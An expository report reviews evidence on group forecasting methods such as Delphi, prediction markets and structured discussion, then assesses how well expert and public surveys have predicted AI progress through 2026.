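#### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, tested all four methods on the same questions. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, most of them with four to six members. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages, such as the share of Americans who were 65 or older in 2000, given that it was 4.1% in 1900. Accurate groups earned extra money, and so did the most successful traders in each market.

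Delphi participants worked at separate computers. They gave estimates, ranges and comments, and answered twice. The markets used play money and an automated market maker so that even a handful of people could trade. Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong asked eight specialists, most of them experienced with prediction markets, to predict the results. None expected ordinary meetings to beat any of the other methods.

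| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Usual rank in participants' ratings of the process |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | Third |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | First |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | Fourth |
| Face-to-face meetings | 7.21 | Second |

The ranking of the methods by error is consistent with the case for structured methods, but the overall differences were not statistically significant. With 11 groups per method, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of a point or two. Delphi was significantly more accurate than meetings on two questions and never significantly less accurate. The markets were not significantly more accurate than meetings on any question and were less accurate on three.

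Graefe and Armstrong also measured how much the exchange added to simple averaging. A typical Delphi participant's first estimate was off by about 9.2 points. Averaging the first estimates within each group would have cut the error to about 6.2, and the second round reduced it to 5.6. Averaging accounted for about 85% of the improvement. The remaining gain was small but statistically significant, whereas the gains over averaging in the nominal groups and the markets were not statistically significant.

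The members had little to exchange, since nobody was likely to have special knowledge of old census figures. The students also had no bosses to defer to. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to have a larger advantage where knowledge is spread among different people and rank matters, but this experiment couldn't test that.

Participants preferred talking to people over typing at computers. They rated nominal groups highest for cooperation and satisfaction, and found markets the most difficult. Traders could see that a price had moved but could not learn why. People liked meetings better than Delphi, even though meetings were the least accurate method. But people in meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers, while Delphi participants had the most, despite also reporting the most disagreement. Satisfaction matters because a manager may ignore an accurate forecast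 if the people who made it disliked the process.

### Criticisms of Delphi and replies to them

RAND itself published one of the harshest critiques of Delphi, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and called their results "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until someone had shown experimentally that it worked.

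#### Pressure to conform

Estimates in a Delphi study generally move closer together from round to round. This could be because participants learn from one another, or just because they don't want to be the odd one out. Delphi's defenders reply that anonymity removes much of the pressure to conform. *The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a favorable review, counts reduced social pressure as one of the method's main strengths. But participants can still see where the majority stands, and Rowe and Wright concede that feedback consisting only of averages may create the pressure Delphi was supposed to prevent.

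Structured exchange may make a panel more accurate because the less-informed members change their estimates most. Rowe and Wright tested this theory in 1996. It holds that members who know more keep their estimates while those who know less move toward the average, which shifts the average toward the better-informed members. In their experiment, the people who were most accurate in the first round changed their answers less afterwards, and the panels became more accurate. But if the people who keep their estimates are merely the most confident, a panel improves only when confident members are also knowledgeable. A 1975 study found that confident people changed less, but Rowe and Wright found no such link. Experiments on social influence have since examined the same question.

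The objection applies more strongly to methods that require agreement. Soares, Colson and colleagues (2024), in *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*, warn that seeking consensus can hide disagreement between experts and make the final distribution too narrow. SHELF's impartial observer is one way to address this, because a reasonable observer who has heard two good arguments should remain unsure, but it depends on a skilled facilitator.

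*Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (Wintle, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that suggests the aim of a discussion can matter a good deal. Groups had to pick the best job candidate by sharing information that different members held. Beforehand, some groups had designed a poster together and agreed on it, while others had debated a tax law. Before discussing the candidates, 11% of people in both conditions preferred the right one. Afterwards, 67% of the groups that had debated chose correctly, compared with 22% of those that had designed a poster. This supports IDEA's rule that nobody has to reach a consensus, although choosing a candidate with all the facts available is easier than forecasting.

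#### The organiser's influence

The facilitator of a Delphi study picks the experts, writes the questions, summarises the reasons and decides when to stop. Experts who never meet can't easily notice when a summary leaves out their best argument. OTexts' *The Delphi method*, a chapter in an online forecasting textbook, treats some of this power as useful, because a good facilitator can direct the panel's attention to unusual forecasts and the reasons for them. A biased facilitator could use the same power to steer the panel.

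Even a number in a question can shift the answers. O'Hagan asked people on training courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales were Muslim, and that more than 2 million were. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities to both, on average, than those who saw it second. About 90 people answered in each order, and the pattern appeared with only one exception across ten courses.

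The newer protocols limit this influence in several ways. In SHELF, the experts name their own upper and lower limits, so the organiser doesn't have to suggest any figures. The experts must also all agree on the exact definition of the quantity, and they confirm that the facilitator's notes fairly describe the discussion. Hemming and colleagues recommend that at least two subject experts, preferably from outside the panel, check the draft questions for bias. In classical Delphi, the open first round gave panel members a say in the questions, but the experiments Rowe and Wright reviewed all left that round out.

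#### Poor reporting

Sackman complained that questions were vague and that nobody had defined the "experts". Fifty years later, Soares and colleagues found similar problems in health research. One review they cite found that 40 health-modelling studies used a structured method to collect expert judgments, while 112 used an informal or unclear one. In another, 23 of 25 company submissions to the body that assesses new treatments for England's health service relied on expert judgment in some form, but only four appraisals included details such as the questionnaire. Researchers who say that a Delphi panel reached "consensus" may mean anything from 51% to 80% agreement.

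Rowe and Wright agree that many studies were badly done but blame the researchers rather than the method. They compare laboratory tests of stripped-down Delphi to a race between dogs and cats in which a Pekinese runs for the dogs instead of a greyhound. The criticism is fair for studies in which students see only an average. But Delphi's 12 wins came largely from the same kind of simplified study, so the objection applies to its successes as well as its failures.

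A better test would randomly assign many real experts to different methods and ask them many questions from their own fields whose answers later become known. O'Hagan writes that researchers have considered such experiments impractical, and that nobody can therefore say which leading protocol is most accurate.

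## When does discussion make a group more accurate?

The Delphi experiments mostly compared whole procedures, so it is hard to tell why exchanging views helps in some cases and not in others. Discussion can reduce the shared bias in the error formula for crowds, as when the one panel member who knows about a transformer shortage tells the others. But it can also raise the correlation between members' errors, if people just copy one another. Discussion makes a group more accurate when the drop in bias reduces error more than the added correlation increases it.

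### How groups go wrong

Herding means adopting other people's views in place of one's own. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people may herd because they believe that others know more or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. Anonymous answers help with the discomfort but not with the belief that others know more, and that belief can mislead a group even if everyone in it is perfectly rational.

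Suppose people announce in turn whether they expect an event, and each has a private clue that points the right way 70% of the time. The first person follows their clue. The second gives the same answer if their clue agrees with it and tosses a coin if it doesn't. Once the first two have given the same answer, the third should repeat it even if their own clue points the other way, because two answers are stronger evidence than one clue. The fourth person learns nothing from the third's answer and is therefore in the same position, as is everyone after that. Economists call this an information cascade. In this example the group settles on the wrong answer about 25% of the time, however many people answer. One person alone is wrong 30% of the time, while a majority of 101 people who answered separately would almost never be wrong.

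*Social learning for resilient data fusion against data falsification attacks* summarises early models of this kind, which showed that individually rational decisions can lead to herd behaviour. The simplest protection is to collect everyone's first answer before anyone sees the others' answers, as Delphi, nominal groups and IDEA all do.

Groups also tend to discuss what everyone already knows. If each of five people has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, a fact that all five know comes up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), while a fact that only one knows comes up 30% of the time. Yet facts that only one person knows are the main reason to hold a discussion. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) lists this focus on shared information among the known failings of teams, along with not looking for evidence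 against the favored view. One remedy is to tell the group who is the expert on what. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, cites a 1995 experiment in which this brought out more of the unshared information. The evidence for appointing a devil's advocate is more mixed, perhaps because people discount objections from someone whose job is to object.

### Seeing other people's numbers

The best-known experiment cited as evidence against social influence involved no discussion. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered each question five times. Between answers, they saw the group's mean on two of the questions, everyone's individual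 estimates on another two, and nothing on the remaining two. Students earned money for every answer within 40% of the truth, with more for closer answers and nothing for agreeing with the others.

When students could see other people's estimates, their answers moved much closer together, but the crowd's error hardly changed. Lorenz and colleagues measured the spread of answers and the crowd's error on a logarithmic scale, because many students had trouble guessing even the right order of magnitude. For example, the true number of assaults was 9,272, but the mean of the students' estimates was 135,051 and the geometric mean was 6,039.

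The experiment's title suggests more damage to the crowd's average than occurred. By the diversity identity, if a crowd's error stays the same while the spread of its guesses falls, the average individual error must fall by exactly as much as the spread. The students therefore became more accurate on average, even though the crowd did not. But anyone who treated their closer agreement as a sign of reliability, such as a government, would have been misled. With the 12 answers ranked, a reader had to go about one person further from the middle in each direction to reach the truth. The students had also become more confident.

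Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the outcome depends on who sees whose answers. They randomly assigned people to a decentralised network, a centralised network or a control condition, and gave them tasks such as estimating the calories in food. In the decentralised network, everyone was linked to the same number of other people. In the centralised network, one person had far more links, and therefore far more influence, than the rest. People in the control condition revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates improved in the decentralised networks and got worse in the centralised ones.

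Discussion can leave a group's mean unchanged or bring it closer to the truth. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 140 and 180, for a mean of 140. If they all see one another's guesses and move halfway toward the mean, the mean stays at 140. But people who know more tend to move less, which is how Rowe and Wright explained improvement in Delphi panels. If the person at 100 moves a tenth of the way and the person at 180 moves halfway, the guesses become 104, 140 and 160, and the mean falls to about 135.

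Now suppose that two of the three see only the third person's guess and move halfway toward it. The mean rises to 160 if the third person guessed 180, and falls to 120 if that person guessed 100. Becker's dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018), which includes the network experiment, concludes that a centralised group's accuracy depends only on the accuracy of its most influential members.

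Following one person can also make a group more accurate. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. Among the Zurich students, a few huge guesses inflated the plain mean, so a single student's first guess was closer to the truth than the mean about 79% of the time. Moving everyone toward a randomly chosen student would therefore usually have improved the mean. When guesses scatter evenly around the truth, the mean starts out close to it, and following any one person is likely to pull it away.

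*Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) uses a mathematical model that reproduces an earlier experiment. It concludes more generally that whether influence helps or harms is an "ill-defined" question unless one knows how diverse and how accurate the crowd was at the start. An organiser can see the diversity but usually not the accuracy, so giving everyone equal influence is the safer choice.

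### Exchanging reasons in small groups

People who can only see numbers can't judge which ones deserve attention. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) let people discuss their answers. At a public event, a speaker asked 5,180 people eight questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and gave them 20 seconds to write down each answer. The audience then formed groups of five, which had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Afterward, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

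The main analysis used the 280 groups with complete data. The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49% smaller than the average of all 1,400 members' first estimates. People's individual second answers were 31% more accurate than their first. A second try alone does not explain this gain, because averages of second answers to the four questions the groups had not discussed improved by less than 3%.

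However, a single group's agreed answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first estimates. The advantage appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups. Navajas and colleagues found that discussion reduced the bias of the answers and made them more similar within each group, but less similar between groups. The invented numbers below show how this produces the result. In this example, the first estimates share a bias of 8, and the averages of different groups typically vary around it by 4. Discussion halves the bias to 4 but doubles the variation to 8.

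| Number of groups averaged | Typical error of first estimates | Typical error of agreed answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| 280 | 8.0 | 4.0 |

Averaging across groups removes the variation that discussion added but can't remove bias, so it helps the agreed answers much more. It works only if the groups don't talk to one another. One big meeting gives the equivalent of the first row. When averaging people's second answers, taking each person from a different group instead of taking whole groups reduced the error by a further 26% on average.

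#### What the groups were doing

To test whether the groups had improved by using a better formula than the mean, Navajas and colleagues simulated seven alternatives, such as taking the median, ignoring wild guesses or following the most confident member. The real groups were more accurate than all seven. In a second experiment, they asked 100 people how their groups had reached agreement. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" at 7.7 on average. They rated averaging the estimates between 3.5 and 5, depending on the question.

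A later study by Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues examined the reasoning more closely. ScienceAlert's *The Reason Groups Make Better Decisions Isn't What You Think* reports that successful groups split a problem into smaller parts, estimated the parts and combined them, which is often called the Fermi method, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. For example, Navajas and colleagues asked about the number of goals in a football World Cup. If one member knows that the 2010 tournament had 64 matches and another thinks a typical match has about 2.5 goals, they can multiply the two numbers to get 160. The true figure was 145. Neither member needs a good initial estimate of the total, so averaging their first guesses could not be relied on to come as close.

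Participation in the discussions was fairly even, so they did not succeed because one clever person dominated them. To test whether the method could be taught, the researchers told some groups to share their estimates and average them, and others to break the problem into parts. The groups that broke the problem into parts were consistently more accurate. An organiser could easily do the same, for example by asking a panel to estimate how many companies might build data centers before estimating how many centers they will build.

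#### Larger crowds

Findings about discussion among five people may not apply to discussion among fifty. In *Does discussion make crowds any wiser?*, Mercier and Claidière (2021) report an experiment with 1,958 visitors to science fairs in 11 French towns. The visitors sat in rooms of 20 to 208 people, and each room worked on one problem. They thought about it alone for about five minutes and then discussed it with the people around them, writing down an answer every minute.

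Two problems had provable answers. In one, people had to say whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one, given that Paul, who is married, is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at John, who is unmarried. The answer is yes, because if Linda is married then she is looking at John, and if she isn't then Paul is looking at her. The share of people who got this right rose from 12% before the discussion to 84% after it. Counting both problems, the majority was right in two of the 13 rooms before the discussion and in all 13 after it. Most people had started out wrong, so a larger poll would have produced the same wrong answer.

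Results were weaker on factual questions, where nobody could prove the answer. People guessed the number of elevators in the Empire State Building, which is 73, and the number of goals in the 2010 World Cup. Individual guesses improved on both. On the elevator question, almost everyone had guessed too low, and discussion moved the mean closer to the truth in all six rooms. On the World Cup question, the mean improved in two rooms and got worse in two. There, discussion mainly corrected extreme guesses in both directions, which averaging would have done anyway. No comparison group stayed silent throughout, so some of the gains may have come from thinking longer, although accuracy on the factual questions had not been improving during the silent minutes.

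### Teams in the forecasting tournament

The Good Judgment Project provides the best evidence on real forecasts, because it randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams. In the first year, Mellers and colleagues divided 1,593 forecasters into three types of condition. Some worked alone. Others worked alone but could see the distribution of other people's forecasts. The rest belonged to teams of up to 25 people who shared information and criticised one another's reasoning on a website. Their average Brier scores, halved to fit the scale from 0 to 1 and averaged over people with different amounts of training, were:

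| Condition | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.208 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.195 | 0.185 | 0.135 |
| In a team | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.108 |

Team members scored about 10% better than people who worked alone in the first week and 27% better in the last. After the first week, seeing other people's numbers produced only a quarter to a third of the teams' advantage. The second year did not test the effect of seeing numbers separately, but team members again did better than people who worked alone, scoring 0.080 against 0.125 in the last week (lower is better).

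These scores are for individual forecasters, and they can improve just because people converge, as the Zurich students did. But convergence is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because forecasters who could see the crowd's numbers could also move toward them, and they gained much less than the teams.

#### Was it the talking?

Working in a team clearly improved accuracy even after Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how early people made their first forecast and how many times they updated it. They made these adjustments because team members might have done better simply by putting in more effort. A forecaster who knows that teammates are watching may check the news and revise more often, and forecasts get easier as the deadline approaches. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (Tetlock, 2015), which covers 743 of the project's forecasters, also treats teamwork, deliberation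 time and frequent updating as separate predictors of accuracy.

Those adjustments don't isolate the effect of discussion, however. Teammates also sent one another news articles, so each could draw on more reading than one person could do. They encouraged one another, saw their team's score on a leaderboard, and had extra training in how to question evidence, explain forecasts and criticise them constructively. Within teams, people who wrote more comments were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of about 0.2), but keen forecasters probably both comment more and research more. The project had no condition in which people shared articles without discussing them, or got the team training and then worked alone. It therefore showed that well-organised teams improve forecasts, but not how much of the improvement came from discussion.

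### A jury theorem with discussion

Condorcet's jury theorem describes people who vote without talking. In *You All Need to Hear This*, Bauer and Haret (2026) prove a version in which voters exchange evidence first. Their result shows that the rules about who speaks can decide the outcome.

Suppose there are nine pieces of evidence, five for the better of two options and four for the worse. Each member of a large group finds three pieces at random and votes for the side with more. Each member has about a 60% chance of being right, so the majority is almost certain to be right on the first vote.

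In Bauer and Haret's model, members who disagree with the majority try to correct it by revealing all their evidence for their own side and none for the other. Members who agree with the majority reveal nothing, because they see nothing to correct. In a large group, the dissenters together hold all four pieces of evidence for the worse option. After they reveal these, every member knows four pieces for the worse option and at most three for the better one, so everyone favors the worse option. Since nobody disagrees any longer, the discussion ends without anyone revealing the five pieces for the better option.

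The outcome changes if each member starts with five pieces instead of three. One person in 126 will by chance start with all five pieces for the better option, and will still prefer it after hearing the other four. These few people are now the dissenters, so they reveal their pieces. Everyone then has all nine, and the group switches back to the better option.

The theorem generalises this to any amount of evidence. The results below are for a very large group and 100 pieces of evidence, 60 of which favour the better option. Odd numbers avoid ties.

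| Pieces each member starts with | First vote | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | Right | Wrong, and discussion ends | – |
| 41 to 63 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| 69 to 79 | Right | Right, and discussion ends | – |
| 81 or more | Right and unanimous | – | – |

Two rounds are therefore enough whenever discussion can succeed, but stopping after one can leave the group at its worst point. Bauer and Haret give the example of Google Maps, where a business can reply to a customer's review but the customer can't reply back. No number of rounds helps members who start with too little evidence, because they have all changed sides before the evidence for the better option comes out. Bauer and Haret admit that this is probably the more realistic case, since few people study 41 of 100 arguments before forming an opinion.

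The failure happens because the majority stays silent. If its members also had to reveal their evidence, the group would see all the evidence in the first round. This supports Rowe and Wright's advice to collect reasons from everyone on a Delphi panel. Oddly, groups with little evidence in Bauer and Haret's simulations often did better when evidence for the better option was slightly harder to find, because that option's supporters then started as a minority and had a reason to speak up.

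Real discussions are less mechanical than the model, whose members accept every piece of evidence, give each piece equal weight and never mislead one another. A real majority would also usually defend its view. But people do often stay quiet when a meeting is going their way, so the model exaggerates a real risk.

### From trivia to forecasts

The experiments conflict less than their titles suggest. Individual answers usually improved when people could learn from one another. The group's average improved more reliably when people answered alone before exchanging reasons, and when nobody had much more influence than the rest. Averaging the answers of several separate groups improved accuracy further. Members also need to differ in what they know or how they think. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) found that even among language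 models, discussion helped mixed groups but not copies of a single model.

Most of this evidence comes from trivia and puzzles. Lorenz, Navajas, Mercier and their colleagues all used questions that already had answers, as did Becker in his network experiment. Such questions may favor discussion, because someone in the group may know the answer or a fact from which the others can work it out. When a group forecasts next year's oil price, nobody knows the answer, and the members can't tell during the discussion which forecast is right.

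The few experiments with forecasts have had less uniform results. Becker's dissertation includes a second experiment, on financial forecasts. Becker concludes from the two experiments that social influence can make both individuals and groups more accurate under the right conditions. Collins describes a much smaller study, in which the psychologist Janet Sniezek asked groups of five students to forecast a campus shop's sales for the next month. Groups that discussed the forecast until they agreed had an error only 0.8% below that of their members' average. Groups that picked their best member and used that person's forecast improved by 7.5%. But the chosen members had usually moved their forecasts toward the group's average after the discussion, which increased their error by 8.5%. With so few groups, these differences could easily be due to chance.

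The Good Judgment Project's results are much stronger, but its questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. Teams had their smallest advantage in the first week of a question, when they had little time to talk and little news to share. On a question about 2040, a panel has plenty of time to talk but may wait years for news that settles an argument.

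## How well have wide polls predicted AI progress?

Wide polls have mostly underestimated AI progress, judging by the forecasts that have resolved so far. The largest miss was in mathematics, where AI did in 2026 what a survey of researchers had forecast for about 2054. A poll of 421 people who followed AI closely did much better on benchmarks, the standard sets of test problems that developers use to compare AI models. The respondents came close to the actual scores on several benchmarks, but even they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies went on to earn.

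### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It invites everyone it can reach who has recently published in certain leading conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that 738 people took the 2022 survey, a response rate of 17%. In 2023 AI Impacts expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, and 2,778 people took part, a response rate of 15%.

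The best-known question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents, picked at random, get a question about every occupation instead. These are the years in which the combined forecast reached 50%:

| Edition | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the forecast date for all occupations was 69 years after the date for all tasks in 2023, and 104 years after it in 2022. Grace and colleagues don't know why. Before the occupation question, respondents answer others about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and have to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. This may lead them to give a later date. Also, only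 the task question includes an instruction to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within set periods, typically 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance that AI would be able to do every task within 17 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 34 years. The published date combines both groups' answers.

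That date also depends on how AI Impacts combines the answers. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. Suppose three researchers put the chance of a milestone by 2047 at 20%, 40% and 90%. The mean is 50%, so the headline date is 2047. The median is only 40%, so using the median would give a later date.

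Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for AI to be able to do every task moved by one year. It then moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts for 32 narrower milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Of the 18 milestones that also appeared in the 2016 survey, 15 had moved later since then, so researchers had not become steadily more optimistic.

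#### Who answers?

Because 85% of the invited researchers did not respond, those who did may have had unusual views. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers reply that they paid people to take part and described the topic vaguely in the invitation. Few respondents were enthusiasts, since only 7.6% had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people.

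AI Impacts also looked up details of people who hadn't responded. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia responded at only 84% of the overall rate, and they tended to expect human-level machines sooner, so fuller participation from them would have made the combined date slightly earlier. If the review is right that optimists were over-represented, a representative survey would have given a later date. Progress has so far been faster than the surveys suggested, so over-representing optimists cannot explain the surveys' error.

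### The mathematics forecast

Most of the long-range dates are still decades away, but one milestone has already arrived. AI Impacts asks when AI could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2023 the combined answer was 27 years, or about 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and released the results in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answer in that survey was about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The four-year shift may mean little, since only a fraction of respondents get each milestone question.

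In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The researchers had expected this to take about 30 years, but it took less than two. Todd says that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

LEAP's panel, asked in August and September 2025, was also far off. Its median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. If an event happens, a 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, which is worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast always gets. A quarter of the experts did much better than the median, giving at least a 50% chance by 2030.

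Metaculus forecasters had put the date at December 2035, but under a stricter rule about how much human help the AI could have. That rule could matter because mathematicians disagreed bitterly over the solution, partly over whose ideas it rested on, as reported in Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem*.

Polling mathematicians instead of AI researchers might not have improved the forecasts. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses in the days after OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October. Tim Santens had considered one of them, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a favorite technique from a paper with Sabine Braun in the solutions to two unrelated problems.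 People who were not surprised had less reason to write in, so the collection can't show how common surprise was.

The forecasts shared an assumption that original mathematics would be among the last things AI learned to do, and polling more people can't remove a shared bias. Respondents to the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could prove publishable theorems. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that 20 years earlier even sceptical computer scientists would have called AI solving Millennium problems a sign that it was time to panic. Todd, who had given a 7% chance by December 2027, expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas.

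### LEAP's forecasts so far

Forecasting errors can show up much sooner in LEAP than in the AI Impacts surveys because many of LEAP's questions resolve within about a year. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP and sends out new questions about every month. The same people stay on the panel, so the institute can compare a person's answers over time. AI Impacts surveys a fresh sample for each edition, which makes it harder to tell whether people have changed their minds.

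Murphy and colleagues found that the experts were unsure and divided, so many panelists may have thought an outcome possible even if it was far from the median.

#### What changed by spring 2026

The eighth wave, in April and May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, nine months earlier. Panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed.

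These averages hide individual changes in both directions. Between the two waves, 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, and 11% lowered theirs by more than one. So participants drew different conclusions from the same nine months of news.

The institute also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the work in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

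#### Forecasts against results

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. The table combines some of Todd's comparisons with the institute's figures.

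| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, Hard (programming), 2026 | Median expert: 14% | At least 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Median expert: 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
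| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The programming forecast failed almost at once. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected a score of 33% only at the end of 2030. Todd puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025. However, a reader of the institute's report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so each one moves the score by almost seven points. Before the jump, the top four models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones.

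The third row uses a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR times how long human experts take on software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, already close to the forecasts for the end of the year.

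The experts' longer forecast on the same measure implied a sharp slowdown. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the second half of 2027, but the median expert said 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037.

Todd's comparison is biased toward finding forecasts too low, because several of the questions were still open. A record score can only rise, so a forecast for December is known to be too low if the record passes it in September, but a forecast above the current record can't be called too high until the year ends. Todd's forecast of $225 billion of revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may well turn out too high, but nobody could score it in October. The size of the misses on mathematics and programming still matters, because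 later results can't make them smaller.

Forecasters mainly underestimated what AI could do and how fast AI companies' income would grow. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by this point.

### A poll that came close

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, ran a survey around the end of 2024 on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, later analysed the results with the organisers. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey had said 2047.

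| Question, for the end of 2025 | Latest figure when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems; 1 is the human experts' level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
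| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and one was too high. Epoch AI also counted the OSWorld forecast as close, but it did so when the best known score was 66%, before a correction raised it to 73%. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, because nobody had tested two of the strongest models on it. Overall, this crowd also tended to underestimate AI, but only slightly on benchmarks.

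The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model called o3, which raised the best score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the median forecast made before the announcement was already out of date by the end of 2024. Those early forecasts turned out about 30 points too low, and the median after the announcement was about 10 points too high. Pooling the two groups offset these errors and gave a forecast of 40%.

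Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' official risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to draw strong conclusions from. Epoch AI thinks people mainly underestimated how much AI could help someone with only basic training to make a biological threat.

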